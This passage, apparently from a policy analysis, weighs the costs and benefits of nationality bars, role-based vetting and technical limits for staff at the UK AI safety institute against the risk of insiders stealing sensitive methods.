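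The bottom row does best in both columns. A bar covering only ten posts provides more than two-thirds of the full rule's benefit for about an eighth of its cost, so these numbers support Corson's advice. This result depends on damage at level 3 being much greater than at level 2, which is a guess, though a plausible one given what the posts involve. At level 1, a nationality bar costs about £206,000 a year and never breaks even.

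The theft rate matters more than any of this. If a citizen's yearly chance of stealing is 1 in 100,000, every break-even figure rises a hundredfold, and the full citizen-only rule is worth its cost only if a theft at level 2 does £210 million of damage. Suppose a leak shut UK AISI out of every company's models for 17 days, as long as the White House did in September, and all its work stopped. The institute would waste roughly £3 million of its £66 million budget. At the high theft rate, a loss of that size would justify either the full citizen-only rule or vetting by role at the ratio of 6. At the low rate it would justify nothing in the table, although a stolen method for defeating a major model's safeguards could harm the public far more than it harmed the institute.

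The table undervalues technical limits, because the formula counts only thefts by staff and leaves out stolen passwords and agents that attack real targets. An institute that tests dangerous models also has to pay for most of these limits whoever it employs. If vetting and limits are already in place and work as assumed, fewer thefts remain for a nationality bar to prevent. H would then have to reach about £6.2 million to justify the cost of the full citizen-only rule, three times the figure for the rule on its own.
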